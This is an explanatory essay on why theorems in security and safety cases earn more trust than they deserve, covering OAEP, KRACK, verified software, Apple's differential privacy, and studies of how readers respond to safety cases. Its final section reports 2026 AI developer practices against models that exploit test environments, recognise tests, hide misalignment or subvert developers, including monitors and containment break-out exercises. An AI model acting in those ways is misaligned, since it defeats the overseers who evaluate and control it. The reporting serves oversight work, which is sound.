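Cryptographers usually prove security by reduction. They show that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe is too hard, such as undoing the RSA encryption function without the key. The conclusion depends on that problem being hard and on a definition of what the attacker can do. For OAEP, the important definition lets the attacker submit any encrypted message except the target and see the decrypted result. Servers can give attackers similar help by accident. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher decrypted messages that used an older RSA format by sending a server many altered versions and noting which ones it rejected as badly formed.

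*Optimal Asymmetric Encryption* (1994), by Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, introduced OAEP, a method that mixes a message with random bits before encryption. Their proof treated two hash functions as perfectly random and was meant to apply to any encryption function that only the holder of the key can undo. Other cryptographers generally took the proof to cover attackers who can have other messages decrypted. OAEP became part of PKCS #1, the main industry standard for RSA.

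Victor Shoup showed in *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001) that the security proof for the OAEP encryption scheme did not cover attackers who can have other messages decrypted after seeing the one they want to read. The proof had assumed, roughly, that nobody could produce a valid encrypted message without knowing the random bits inside it. Suppose the encryption function reveals one part of its input and lets people flip chosen bits in the other part without seeing them. An attacker can then turn the target into a second valid encrypted message that uses the same random bits but flips one bit of the hidden message. The rules allow the attacker to have this second message decrypted because it is not the target. The attacker then flips the bit back and reads the original, without ever having known the random bits.

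A function with these properties could still be impossible to undo without the key, so it would meet the theorem's stated condition. Shoup also showed that the standard kind of reduction could not repair the proof. Cryptographers had to give up the general theorem, which had been among the best known in their field.

RSA does not have the weakness in this example. Shoup proved that OAEP was secure with one common form of RSA, and Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues extended the result in *RSA-OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (2001). A property of RSA that does not appear in the original proof had been protecting users. The new theorem was also weaker in practice, because an attacker with a one in a million chance of breaking OAEP would, by its reduction, have only about a one in a trillion chance of undoing RSA. Experts' confidence that RSA is hard to undo therefore supports much less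 confidence in OAEP than "provably secure" suggests.

At the conference where Shoup presented his result, James Manger described an attack that would work even if the proofs had no gaps. If software that followed the OAEP standard revealed which step of decryption had failed, an attacker could decrypt a message with about a thousand queries. The proofs assumed that an attacker would learn only that decryption had failed.

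### KRACK, an attack outside the theorem

When a phone joins a password-protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, the device that provides the connection. This handshake confirms that both devices have the password and sets a new key for encrypting their traffic. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), Changhua He, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the handshake keeps the key secret and lets each device verify the other's identity.

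Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on the same handshake in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017). They called it KRACK, and every Wi-Fi device they tested was vulnerable to some version of it. The basic version works as follows:

1. The phone receives the third message, installs the new key and sends the fourth message.
2. The attacker, who is relaying the signals, blocks the fourth message.
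3. The access point assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again, as the standard requires.
4. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter.

The counter is meant to stop the phone from encrypting two packets with the same key and packet number. Wi-Fi encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends on both. If two packets use the same stream, an attacker can combine the encrypted packets so that the stream cancels out. An attacker who knows or can guess one packet can then read the other, and much internet traffic is predictable enough to guess.

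Both of the theorem's conclusions are still true despite the attack, because the attacker never learns the key that the two devices agreed on and never impersonates either of them in the handshake. As Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out, the proof's model did not include the installation of the key, so the theorem did not rule out a phone installing it twice. Separate proofs about the encryption method assumed that packet numbers never repeat. Each proof was sound, but nobody had proved that the handshake would keep packet numbers from repeating.

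Some versions of Android were even more vulnerable because they erased the key from memory after installing it, so the second installation used a key made entirely of zeros. The negotiated key was still secret, consistent with the theorem, but the phone was no longer using it. Windows and iPhones resisted the basic attack because they violated the standard by not accepting the repeated third message, though they were vulnerable to another version of the attack.

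Manufacturers could fix the problem with a software update that stopped devices from reinstalling a key. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger, 2020) later modeled the protocol in more detail, including key installation and packet counters, and proved that the repaired version resists attacks of this kind. The first theorem had been too narrow, and a broader one was possible once people knew what to include.

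### The argument over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had started a dispute about such proofs before KRACK. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which they circulated in 2004 and published in 2007, they objected to that term and preferred "reductionist arguments." A reduction shows that one problem is at least as hard as another, under a particular definition of an attack, and they thought outsiders would take "provable security" to mean far more. They also complained that many of the reductions were too loose to justify many conclusions about the key lengths in use, and took the seven years before Shoup's discovery as a sign that few people read long proofs carefully.

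Koblitz wrote in a 2007 essay that proofs can lead designers to remove safeguards. The designer of HMQV, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, had dropped an older check on the other party's public key because a proof seemed to show it was unnecessary. Menezes found a mistake in the proof and showed that, without the check, some versions of HMQV could be attacked. The faulty proof had made the design worse as well as creating false confidence in it.

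Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that their criticism rested on misconceptions about theoretical research. He defended rigorous definitions and proofs as the basis of modern cryptography, and thought mistakes in some proofs were no reason to return to relying on designers' intuition. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory in *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007), where he asked theorists and practitioners to think harder about what a security proof means in practice.

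Koblitz and Menezes had the stronger argument that "provable security" is a misleading name, and Goldreich had the stronger argument that designing without proofs is worse. The format that Bleichenbacher broke in a realistic attack had no security proof, while OAEP survived as a design even though its proof was faulty. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that writing a proof can improve a design even when the proof is wrong. Shoup could find the gap in OAEP's proof only because Bellare and Rogaway had published a precise argument.

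### Sixteen bugs in verified software

For software, researchers can compare verified and unverified programs directly. Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues did something close to this in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). A distributed system is a group of computers that work together as one service, for example to store data. It must give consistent answers even if some computers crash or messages arrive late, and programmers often get this wrong.

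The study examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers read the code, including the parts that the proofs did not cover, and tested the running systems. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and other software | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Tools that check the proofs | 2 |
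| Verified protocols | 0 |

Some of the bugs were serious enough to crash servers, give clients wrong answers or undermine the proof. Verdi's proof, for instance, assumed that unverified code would save a server's state correctly, but a crash at the wrong moment could lose data. One bug in the tools could make the checker accept an incorrect program.

The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. Bug reports for similar unverified systems did include protocol mistakes, so the proofs had probably removed the kind of error they were meant to remove. Most of the remaining bugs were in a small part of the unverified code, at its boundary with the verified code. The proofs also relied on the operating system, compiler and processor, any of which might have been faulty. The researchers built tests for the boundary that could detect 13 of the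 16 bugs automatically.

This pattern is useful to a developer with limited time, because testing the boundary in these three systems would have found most of the bugs, while rereading the proofs would have found none. However, three research systems are a small sample, and although a careful team found no bugs in the verified protocols, it could have missed some.

### What verification achieved

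A larger test of verified software involved compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs and compared the results from different compilers. They found bugs in every compiler they tested and reported more than 325 to the developers. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, had a few bugs in its unverified parts. They found none in its verified middle section after about six years of processor time, though all the other compilers had bugs in their middle sections.

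The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use the computer's memory and devices, so a bug in it can expose everything else. Gerwin Klein, Kevin Elphinstone and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that they had proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code conform to its specification. If the proof's assumptions hold, a class of common faults, including crashes and writes outside the permitted memory, cannot occur.

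The work also improved the program. Testing had already found 16 defects in the C code, and verification found another 144. These were real mistakes in code that a skilled team had written with verification in mind, and finding them was a benefit even for someone who doesn't trust the final theorem.

In a later project funded by the US Department of Defense, engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned helicopter on top of seL4. Klein and colleagues describe the result in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018). Professional attackers started with full control of the part of the system that ran the camera, and tried but failed to get from there to the rest of the helicopter's mission computer. This is better evidence than the theorem alone, because the attackers could exploit any false assumption they found.

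The seL4 team publishes the assumptions behind its proof and did not claim that a computer running the kernel is secure in every respect. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct, and later work removed that assumption for some processors by checking the compiled machine code. The verification took about 20 person-years, including developing tools and methods, for a program that is tiny by commercial standards.

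### Apple's privacy guarantee

In 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to learn about its customers' habits, such as which emoji they use, without learning about any individual. Differential privacy is a mathematical definition that Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and colleagues introduced in 2006. In the version that Apple used, each device adds random noise to the information before sending it. For any two things that a user might have typed, x and x′, and any report y that the device might send:

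P(y | x) ≤ e^ε × P(y | x′)

The privacy parameter ε limits how much anyone can learn from a report. If ε is zero, what the user typed has no effect on the probability of any report, so the reports reveal nothing about the user and are useless to the company. As ε grows, the reports become more accurate and the protection gets weaker.

In a survey with one yes-or-no question, a device can meet the definition by giving the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. When ε is 1, about 27% of the answers are false. The company knows this rate, so it can still estimate how many people would say yes, but it can't be sure of any one person's answer. When ε is 16, about one answer in nine million is false.

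The theorem also limits how far a suspicion about someone can grow. This table shows the highest probability that an observer could justifiably reach, starting from an even chance or from one in a million:

| ε | Starting from 50% | Starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.0007% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.005% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 99.99999% | 90% |

Apple did not initially say what ε was. Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues worked it out by analysing the code and behaviour of macOS 10.12, in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). For each piece of data, ε was 1 or 2, which most specialists would consider reasonable. But a device could send several pieces a day, and the values of ε add up when the reports concern the same person. For the four uses that Apple first announced, the total could reach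 16 per day. The allowance was renewed every day, so the limit after a week was 112. At that level, the theorem does not rule out an observer becoming certain of almost anything.

Apple disputed this way of counting. It told *Wired* that the researchers should not add together different types of data, and that it did not keep identifiers that would let it connect the reports to one user. This is a fair point about the real risk, but the assurance would then depend on Apple's promise about what it stores, and the theorem's appeal was that customers would not have to trust Apple.

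The total ε is also an upper limit, and actual losses can be much smaller. Suppose a device answers the same yes-or-no question 16 times, with fresh noise and an ε of 1 each time. An observer who goes with the majority, and guesses when tied, will be right about 97% of the time. The theorem's limit for a total ε of 16 would allow 99.99999%. But 97% accuracy already leaves a sensitive fact poorly protected, even though each answer had a respectable ε.

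The theorem held throughout, and Apple's claim to use differential privacy was accurate, but the term applies to a system with an ε of 0.1 and to one with an ε of 100. Customers who agreed to share their data could not tell the difference. McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, told *Wired* that an ε of 14 per day, which the researchers had found in an iPhone system, was "relatively pointless". At the end of 2017 Apple published more about its methods, including ε values for several uses.

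### From secret parameters to public guidelines

For *Differential Privacy in Practice* (2019), Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed people who were using differential privacy and found no agreement about how to choose ε. As a remedy, they proposed a public Epsilon Registry, in which organisations would disclose their ε values and other details of how they had applied the method. Newcomers could learn from earlier choices, and outsiders could criticise companies whose protection was weak. A registry would have removed most of the mystery in Apple's case. It would not have settled whether 16 per day was acceptable, though a company that has to publish such a figure may prefer to reduce it.

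*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2025, presents a guarantee as a pyramid with ε near the top. The meaning of ε depends on the layers beneath it, which include how well the software works, who has access to the raw data and how the organisation collected it. A small ε gives little protection if an intruder can copy the raw data from a server.

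NIST also asks evaluators to identify the unit of privacy, meaning what the guarantee protects. An ε of 1 for each emoji is a much weaker guarantee than an ε of 1 for everything a person ever types, and confusing the two was the main problem with Apple's figures. NIST warns about software faults too. Ilya Mironov showed in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* (2012) that the way computers round numbers can leave traces in the noise that reveal the private data. The guidelines are voluntary and don't set one acceptable value of ε for every use, but a buyer who follows them will at least know what to ask for besides the theorem.

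### How often was the proof at fault?

| Case | The proof | Assumptions or scope |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER | One hand proof was wrong, and the most important machine-checked proof was unfinished | The advertisements claimed more than anyone had proved |
| OAEP | Wrong | Software could leak information that the proof ignored |
| KRACK | Held | The model left out key installation |
| Verified distributed systems | No known mistake in the verified protocols | 14 bugs in connecting code and specifications; two more in the checking tools |
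| Apple | Held | The bound was too loose, and customers did not know ε |

Counting OAEP and KRACK separately, the central proof was wrong in one of the five cases, and another case included a mistaken hand proof. All five had problems with assumptions or scope. Both mistaken proofs were checked only by people, but machine checking can also fail, as the two faulty tools show.

These figures are not failure rates. Four of the five cases are well known because something went wrong, and theorems that people relied on without incident rarely get written about. A gap in a proof may also be harder to notice than a successful attack, so more faulty proofs could be in use than the table suggests. The study of distributed systems is closer to a fair sample, because the systems were chosen for being verified and not for having failed, but it covered only three. To estimate a rate, researchers would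 have to pick a set of theorems before knowing how they turned out, then follow all of them. Until someone does, the engineers at the pharmacy company can't use this history to tell whether 99% is the right confidence to have in a proof.

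## Why do readers give theorems more credit than they have earned?

Customers who bought VIPER or shared data with Apple could not easily have found out how little the mathematics covered. But specialists could read the Wi-Fi proof in full, and it still took twelve years for anyone to publish an attack that exploited the gap in its model.

Some readers may give theorems too much credit because they are impressed by mathematics they can't follow. There are also institutional causes, which arise when people in an organisation need a system to be approved and have little reason to look for problems. A clearer explanation might help an impressed reader but would do little for an organisation that prefers not to know. Researchers have run experiments on the psychological causes, while the evidence for the institutional ones comes mostly from accident investigations and argument.

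### A meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether people rate research more highly when it contains meaningless mathematics. He had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by equations. He recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. All reported having a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and experience reading research.

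Each participant read the abstracts of two published papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else that the symbols could stand for.

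Participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on average. This table gives the difference by field of degree, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from Eriksson's means and standard deviations:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −6 to 3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −6 to 12 |
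| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2 to 11 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5 to 22 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 2 to 8 |

Experience did not seem to weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson concludes that the effect was absent in both medicine and the mathematical fields, but the medical group had only 16 people, too few to say much about that field. He also warns that something other than mathematical training might explain the difference between fields.

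Another weakness of the experiment is that no participant saw an abstract with an extra sentence but no equation. The added sentence claimed that the researchers had also developed a model. Readers who did not realise that the model was irrelevant might have given credit for the extra work, and perhaps would have done so without the symbols.

No one appears to have directly replicated Eriksson's experiment, and the evidence on similar effects is mixed. Eriksson compares his result with an experiment by Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in which people judged explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were good and some merely restated the finding, and the researchers added irrelevant neuroscience to half of each kind. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, but experts did not. In 2014, Tal and Wansink reported that adding a trivial chart to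 a statement about a new drug made the statement more persuasive. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* repeated their study with a total of 623 people and found that text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. Charts differ from equations and can help people understand the data, but the failed replication is still a reason not to rely heavily on a single experiment.

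### Readers also avoid equations

Equations don't always impress people, and biologists tend to cite papers less when they contain many of them. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and how often other researchers had cited each paper by 2011. For each additional equation per page in the main text, a paper received 28% fewer citations. The drop was 35% for citations from papers they classed as non-theoretical, while citations from theoretical papers showed no clear decline.

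Equations in an appendix had no detectable effect on citations. But the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 52% more, so the data can't rule out an effect as large as the one for equations in the main text.

Gibbons (2012) objected that citation counts cannot separate the effect of equations from that of theoretical content. A paper with many equations may be less useful to field biologists. Physics World reports that the physicist Jonathan Kollmer and colleagues found no drop in citations for papers with more equations among 1,000 papers from a leading physics journal. Higginson and Fawcett (2016) replied in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* that Kollmer's team had compared graphs without a statistical test. Higginson and Fawcett ran one on the same data and found 6% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. The effect therefore seems much weaker among people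 who are used to mathematics, and Gibbons's objection applies to the physics data as well.

These results are compatible with Eriksson's, because people can admire a paper and still not use it. In a safety case, that combination would be worse than either reaction alone. A hospital board might give the company credit for having a theorem and never open the appendix that lists its assumptions. Fawcett and Higginson recommend moving some equations to an appendix, but they warn that the main text may then gloss over assumptions that affect the conclusions. They advise stating the assumptions clearly in the main text, which would also be sensible in a safety case.

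We can't infer much about a regulator from either result. A biologist who dislikes a paper can cite another one, but a regulator has to deal with the safety case that the company submitted. Eriksson's participants had a few minutes, no one to question and nothing at stake, while a regulator can take months and hire a mathematician. The theorem in a safety case is also usually relevant, so it deserves some credit, and the regulator has to decide how much. Eriksson's result is a better reason to worry about the hospital's board, whose members may have little mathematical training or time. But the board would probably see a phrase like "proved 99% honest" instead of an equation, and neither study tested the effect of the word "proved".

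### When an organisation needs the answer to be yes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known institutional criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and overlook the rest. Engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is. Leveson would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe. At the pharmacy company, an engineer assigned to support claim 1 could cite the theorem and stop there, and nobody would be assigned to check whether the drug handbook was out of date.

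The inquiry into the Nimrod crash found an organisation that behaved in much this way. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the inquiry, found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for decades. The work became a paperwork exercise that missed the most important dangers. BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the task was complete, although it had left about 40% of the hazards open.

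The Nimrod case involved no theorem, so it shows that a safety document can gain unearned credibility without mathematics. We can't tell from one case how common such documents are.

Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander named the general problem in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017). An organisation suffers from probative blindness when a safety activity gives people confidence out of proportion to what they can learn from it about the actual danger. Their examples come from past accidents and everyday safety work. Like the Nimrod inquiry, these show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs.

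A check is evidence about a danger only if its result would probably differ if the danger were present. Suppose the pharmacy company has a mathematician check its proof. The proof assumes the answer key is right, so the mathematician will approve a valid proof whether or not the key is right. Engineers who were 90% confident in the key before the check should still be 90% confident afterwards.

Now suppose two pharmacists check the key itself. If they would approve a good key 95% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, their approval should raise the engineers' confidence in the key from 90% to about 99%. A board receiving two reports headed "independent check passed" might find them equally reassuring, although only the pharmacists' report is evidence about the key. The mathematician's check is still useful because it could reveal an error in the proof.

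### Do safety cases work?

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins respond to these criticisms in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021). All three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, and Alexander co-wrote the paper on probative blindness. They reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a safety case at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk that deserves attention.

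Other proponents have changed the method to deal with it. Bloomfield and Rushby, for example, require defeaters to be recorded, which gives someone the job of looking for problems. That person may still miss the awkward ones, and an engineer under pressure could fill the list with doubts that are easy to answer.

Habli and colleagues looked for evidence that safety cases improve safety and found very little. The main review of effectiveness relied on published papers, few of which reported systematic studies, and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Reports from large projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Better research would be difficult because companies seldom publish their safety cases or share data, and few managers would pay to assure the same system twice for comparison.

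Habli and colleagues do not infer that safety cases fail. Most other safety activities have not been shown to work either, and the useful question is whether a safety case does more good than spending the same money on something else, such as following detailed technical standards. Habli and colleagues also describe a pessimistic possibility, in which safety cases take money from other safety work and achieve nothing except convincing engineers that safety cases are valuable. That would be probative blindness across an industry. They do not claim that this is happening, but they want researchers to test such negative explanations alongside the favourable ones.

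Until researchers do so, neither developers nor critics have good evidence on whether putting a theorem in a safety case will expose its weak assumptions or hide them.

### Should the argument itself be formal?

Some researchers want to go beyond citing proofs as evidence and write the safety argument itself in formal logic, so that a computer can check it. Graydon surveyed these proposals in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015). He searched four digital libraries for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument", and looked at only the first sixty results when a search returned too many. He picked 72 papers based on their titles and abstracts, and kept 20 after examining the full texts. He selected the papers alone, which he considered adequate for listing the kinds of proposal but not for estimating how common each was.

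Six of the 20 papers claimed or implied that checking an argument by machine would justify more confidence in its conclusion. None offered substantial evidence for this. Only one tried to show that real safety arguments contain errors a machine could catch, but it cited a study by Greenwell and colleagues that found fallacies of a different kind.

A computer can detect a mistake in the form of an argument, such as a conclusion that contradicts a premise, but not a mistake about what the words mean. In Graydon's example, a program is given the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank. It derives the conclusion that the Desert Bank, a financial institution, is next to a river. The logic is valid, but a person would see the mistake immediately.

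Graydon also worried that formal arguments would have fewer readers. A safety argument has to explain the system to managers, operators, mechanical engineers and safety assessors, many of whom never learned formal logic. Some of them will later change how the system works or how people use it. If they misunderstand the argument, they may introduce more dangerous errors than computer checking removed, in which case formalisation would have made the system less safe. He treats this as a possibility that someone should measure.

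In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby (2013) argues for formalising safety cases. He distinguishes logic doubt, about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, from epistemic doubt, about the premises themselves. A safety case can run to thousands of pages, and two reviewers of the same one often find different flaws. If a computer removed the logic doubt, reviewers could spend their time on the premises. Because people are prone to confirmation bias, Rushby also wants reviewers to challenge the premises by switching one off and seeing whether the proof of safety still succeeds.

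Rushby tries this on a small published safety case for a system with two protection systems. Translating the case into logic reveals that one paragraph, about how carefully the developers built each protection system, is barely connected to the rest of the argument. He then imagines reviewers who doubt that the two systems together can prevent two of the hazards from occurring at once. When they remove that premise, the proof fails. The developers add evidence that a similar pair of systems worked elsewhere, but the reviewers doubt that too, and the proof fails again. The reviewers then accept that the two doubtful arguments are good enough in combination. Rushby adds a premise that at least one of them is right, and the proof succeeds.

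The method is appealing because the reviewers can see exactly what they are accepting. But the result could mislead someone else, because the computer reports the same success as it would if both arguments were strong. A manager who sees only the word "verified" won't know that safety depends on a judgement about two arguments the reviewers had doubted.

Graydon also objects to dividing the work between people and machines because reviewers often can't judge a premise without seeing how the argument uses it. For example, a measurement of a program's running time may be accurate when the program runs without interruption, but useless if the argument applies it to a program that other tasks can interrupt. A reviewer who looked only at the measurement would approve it. Rushby's reviewers avoid this problem if they explore the whole argument, which requires them to be able to read it.

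Neither of them had tested how reviewers perform, and Graydon credits Rushby as the only author in the survey to acknowledge that the benefits were still a hypothesis. Graydon's survey left out papers in which a proof is just one item of evidence, so it doesn't directly cover citing a theorem such as the one for debate. But the concern about readers still applies, since few members of a hospital board could read that theorem either.

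### An experiment on the readers of safety cases

None of these studies tests whether alignment theorems sway the people who read AI safety cases. Graydon proposed the closest design, which would give readers from different professions either a formal or an informal version of the same safety argument, then measure how fast they read and how much they understood. To find out whether readers give a theorem too much credit, researchers would also have to measure what those readers believe.

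Researchers could use a short safety case for the AI research agent in the debate sketch. Half the readers would see the main result as a numbered theorem with notation, and the other half would see the same result and conditions in ordinary words. Both versions would say that mathematicians had proved and checked the result, so that the two groups had the same information. Within each half, some readers would learn from the body of the document that the company had tested the stability condition and found that it held, and the others would learn that nobody had tested it.

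Every reader would then estimate the chance that the agent seriously sabotages the research in its first year, decide whether to approve the agent, and name the one piece of further evidence they most want. A careful reader's answers should depend on whether the company tested the stability condition, but not on the notation. Readers would be giving the theorem unearned credit if the notation made them think the agent safer or worry less about the missing test. The evidence they asked for would show whether they had noticed which condition was in doubt.

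This design would avoid the main weakness in Eriksson's, because both groups would read about the same amount of work. A third group could receive the short summary that a board would normally see, with the conditions left out. Comparing its answers with the other groups' answers would show how much of the unearned credit comes from the mathematics and how much from the missing conditions.

The readers should include regulators, board members, safety engineers and machine-learning researchers, because Eriksson's results suggest that training may matter. Finding enough of them would be difficult. If their risk estimates varied about as much as the rating differences in Eriksson's study, an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of five percentage points between the two main versions would require about 550 readers. For a difference of ten points, it would require about 140. A regulator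 could test readers in conditions closer to those of real decisions by using the versions in its own staff training, where readers would have more time and could ask the company questions.

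## Do AI developers and regulators rely on such theorems now?

No frontier AI developer is known to have justified training or releasing a model by citing an alignment theorem. Researchers have foreseen that formal results could give frontier AI safety cases more credibility than they have earned, but nobody appears to have reported a case. Developers base their safety claims mainly on tests, monitoring and containment. According to outside reviewers, at least one has claimed more than its evidence supported, but that evidence was a survey, not a proof.

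### What OpenAI counts as evidence

OpenAI's September guidelines describe what the company wants to know before it continues a training run. Under the guidelines, The Indian Express reports, developers should review training data by hand and with AI agents, and penalise models that try to exploit flaws in their test environments. Developers should also block further work if a model's recognition of tests passes a set threshold, keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and monitor runs with a system that can pause them automatically.

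In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the guidelines' main headings, which include alignment tests, worst-case stress tests, written dissents and approval by senior leaders, but not proofs. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but he doubts that even then they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

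OpenAI has also relied on empirical evidence in its decisions this year. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment". The claims that outside assessors will examine at OpenAI are also empirical. One is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

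In November, OpenAI said that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it relies heavily on containment. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. An alignment theorem would add little to a safety case built this way, because the containment is supposed to work even if the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A proof about the containment software, like the one for the seL4 kernel, would be more useful.

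That changes when people start using the model for real work. OpenAI says that alignment and system-level controls become more important as a model gains wider access. If developers begin to cite alignment theorems, they will probably do so at this stage, when fewer barriers limit the harm from a false assumption.

### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to the form of a safety case. Its argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and the seventh is that its list of threats is good enough. There is no theorem in the headings, though there could be one in the text beneath them.

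In an earlier set of safety case sketches, Anthropic's researchers wrote that it is "probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee" that an AI system is safe in the real world. They still wanted a safety case to be clear enough to check and, ideally, to bound the probability of catastrophe.

The third claim in the August report is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and is unknown to Anthropic. Four weaker claims support this, about Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the training of the current models, and an assessment of their alignment.

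The combined strength of four such reasons depends on whether they are independent. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment would be 50% without them and each reason divides the odds by four. Four independent reasons would reduce the chance to about 0.4%, but if all four were the same reason, it would fall only to 20%. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This could weaken more than one of the four reasons at once.

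The seventh claim has the same role as the assumption that the insulin pump's hazard log is complete. If Anthropic has missed a way for a model to cause a catastrophe, good evidence about the listed ways will not help. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an online analysis of the report, finds the arguments for this claim unsatisfying, as well as those for the eighth claim, that there is little risk of somebody deliberately making a model misaligned.

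The clearest example of overstated evidence comes from Anthropic's February report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on the risks of automating AI research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used the model, but METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

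This resembles the step from "errs on at most 1% of questions from its training distribution" to "proved 99% honest". Both use a narrow result to support a much broader claim. The survey may have been easier to challenge because it lacked the authority of a proof. The weakness of the argument did not show that the risk was high. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) later summarised METR as questioning a risk report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

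Feakins and colleagues note that Google DeepMind also includes safety cases in its safety framework. A company can commit to using safety cases without deciding how much a theorem should count in them.

### What the law asks for

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework every year. According to a summary by Aesop Academy (2026), the framework must explain how the company identifies, reduces and governs catastrophic risks. Companies must therefore explain their reasoning, but this requirement does not determine which reasons are good enough.

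In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to Aesop Academy's summary, its topics include risk assessment, security, incident response and advice from outside experts. According to the framework, OpenAI also draws on international risk management standards such as ISO 42001. Neither description gives formal proof a special status or mentions a duty to state a theorem's assumptions. Short descriptions can leave out detailed rules about evidence, so this is only weak evidence about what the law requires.

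Two recent proposals would make the quality of evidence matter more. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model. Regulators could then block training if they found the risk unacceptable, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). Hours later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit on capability, as InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want the criteria for the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor a model. They did not specify how to enforce the limits.

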